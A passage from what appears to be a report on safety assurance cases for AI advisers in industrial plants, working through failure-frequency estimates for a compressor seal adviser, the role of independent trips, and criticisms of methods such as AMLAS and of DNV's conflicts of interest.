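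| **Barriers:** the trip stops the compressor in time, and fails at most 5 times in 1,000 | Failure data, regular tests, and drawings that show separate sensors | A seal could fail faster than the trip can respond |

These are the same figures as for the reactor's feed rate in the chemical plant, so if all five subclaims hold, the expected frequency is again half the limit. The model subclaim is the least certain, and if the model gave dangerous advice once a year, the expected frequency would be five times the limit. Adding another independent barrier that doesn't depend on the quality of the advice would probably be a better response than running more accuracy tests.

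The company can answer the other objections by excluding worn seals from the validated range until it has data on them, repeating the planted errors every few months, and measuring how long the trip takes to stop the machine. Someone should also confirm that the adviser, the gauge and the trip don't share a sensor, because a fault in a shared sensor would undermine three subclaims at once.

#### When the advice becomes urgent

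Suppose the supplier adds a feature that detects the first signs of seal damage and recommends either stopping the compressor within three minutes or continuing to run it. The user subclaim changes most, because operators have no time to check the advice. The company can show at best that they act on it promptly, so the expected frequency rises tenfold, to five times the limit.

To meet the limit again, the company would have to show that dangerous advice comes no more than once in 50 years, which it cannot credibly claim for software without a SIL. It could instead strengthen the barriers subclaim, for instance by adding a second automatic trip that works on a different principle and divides the frequency by 10. It would then have to show that the two trips don't fail together and that both act fast enough.

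The remaining subclaims keep their purpose but need different evidence. The data must include rapid seal failures, with readings frequent enough to show how they develop. Tests of the model should concentrate on false reassurance, as with the kick adviser. The interface needs to give a single clear instruction because the operator has no time to interpret a range.

### Criticisms and replies

A company could collect all 34 of AMLAS's items of evidence without making anyone more certain that its compressor is safe. Adler and Klaes discussed assurance cases with experts from industry, insurance and standards bodies, and report that two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case. They also cite research that found "no plausible justification" for relying on existing methods of quantifying confidence in assurance arguments when deciding which critical systems to deploy.

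They reply that a conventional standard also contains an argument for why its requirements make a system safe, but leaves it unstated, so nobody notices when it no longer applies. This is a good reason to write the argument down, but doing so doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it critically. A company could make that more likely by paying an outside engineer to look for flaws in its case rather than to approve it.

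Cost is a more serious problem for small operators. Adler and Klaes say that people with a strong background in both safety and data science are extremely rare, and concede that a checklist can be quicker and cheaper. Suppliers could spread the cost by preparing the data and model parts of the case once for all their customers, who would add the parts on users and barriers. However, suppliers may want to keep details of their models secret, and customers then couldn't check those parts. For a small plant, the cheapest option is often to install an independent gauge and a trip, so that less depends on the advice.

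There is also little evidence that any of these methods reduces accidents. They are new, and major accidents are too rare for a quick comparison. If plants without a method had one major accident per 1,000 years of operation and the method halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 47,000 years of operation in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could get useful results much sooner by giving several teams the same flawed AI adviser and counting how many flaws each team finds with and without the method. This would not prove that a method prevents accidents, but it could identify methods that are unlikely to because they don't help teams find more flaws.

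Some organisations that write the guidance could profit from it. DNV wrote RP-0671, sells assurance services and advised Havtil on which guidance is relevant. When it announced a later paper on AI assurance, DNV said it was already working with companies and urged more to join. Similarly, Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the training company CAE were in the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, along with the FAA.

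The usual defence is that few others have the necessary knowledge. DNV's advice to Havtil also included points against DNV's commercial interest, such as the limits of its RP-A203 and the view that adding independent barriers is often far easier than proving an AI system safe. But the conflict of interest remains, and it matters most where the guidance leaves the pass mark to judgement, because the same firm may then both supply the method and decide whether a system passes. Industry guidelines with published pass marks would let a company take its evidence to a competing assessor and let the regulator check the result.
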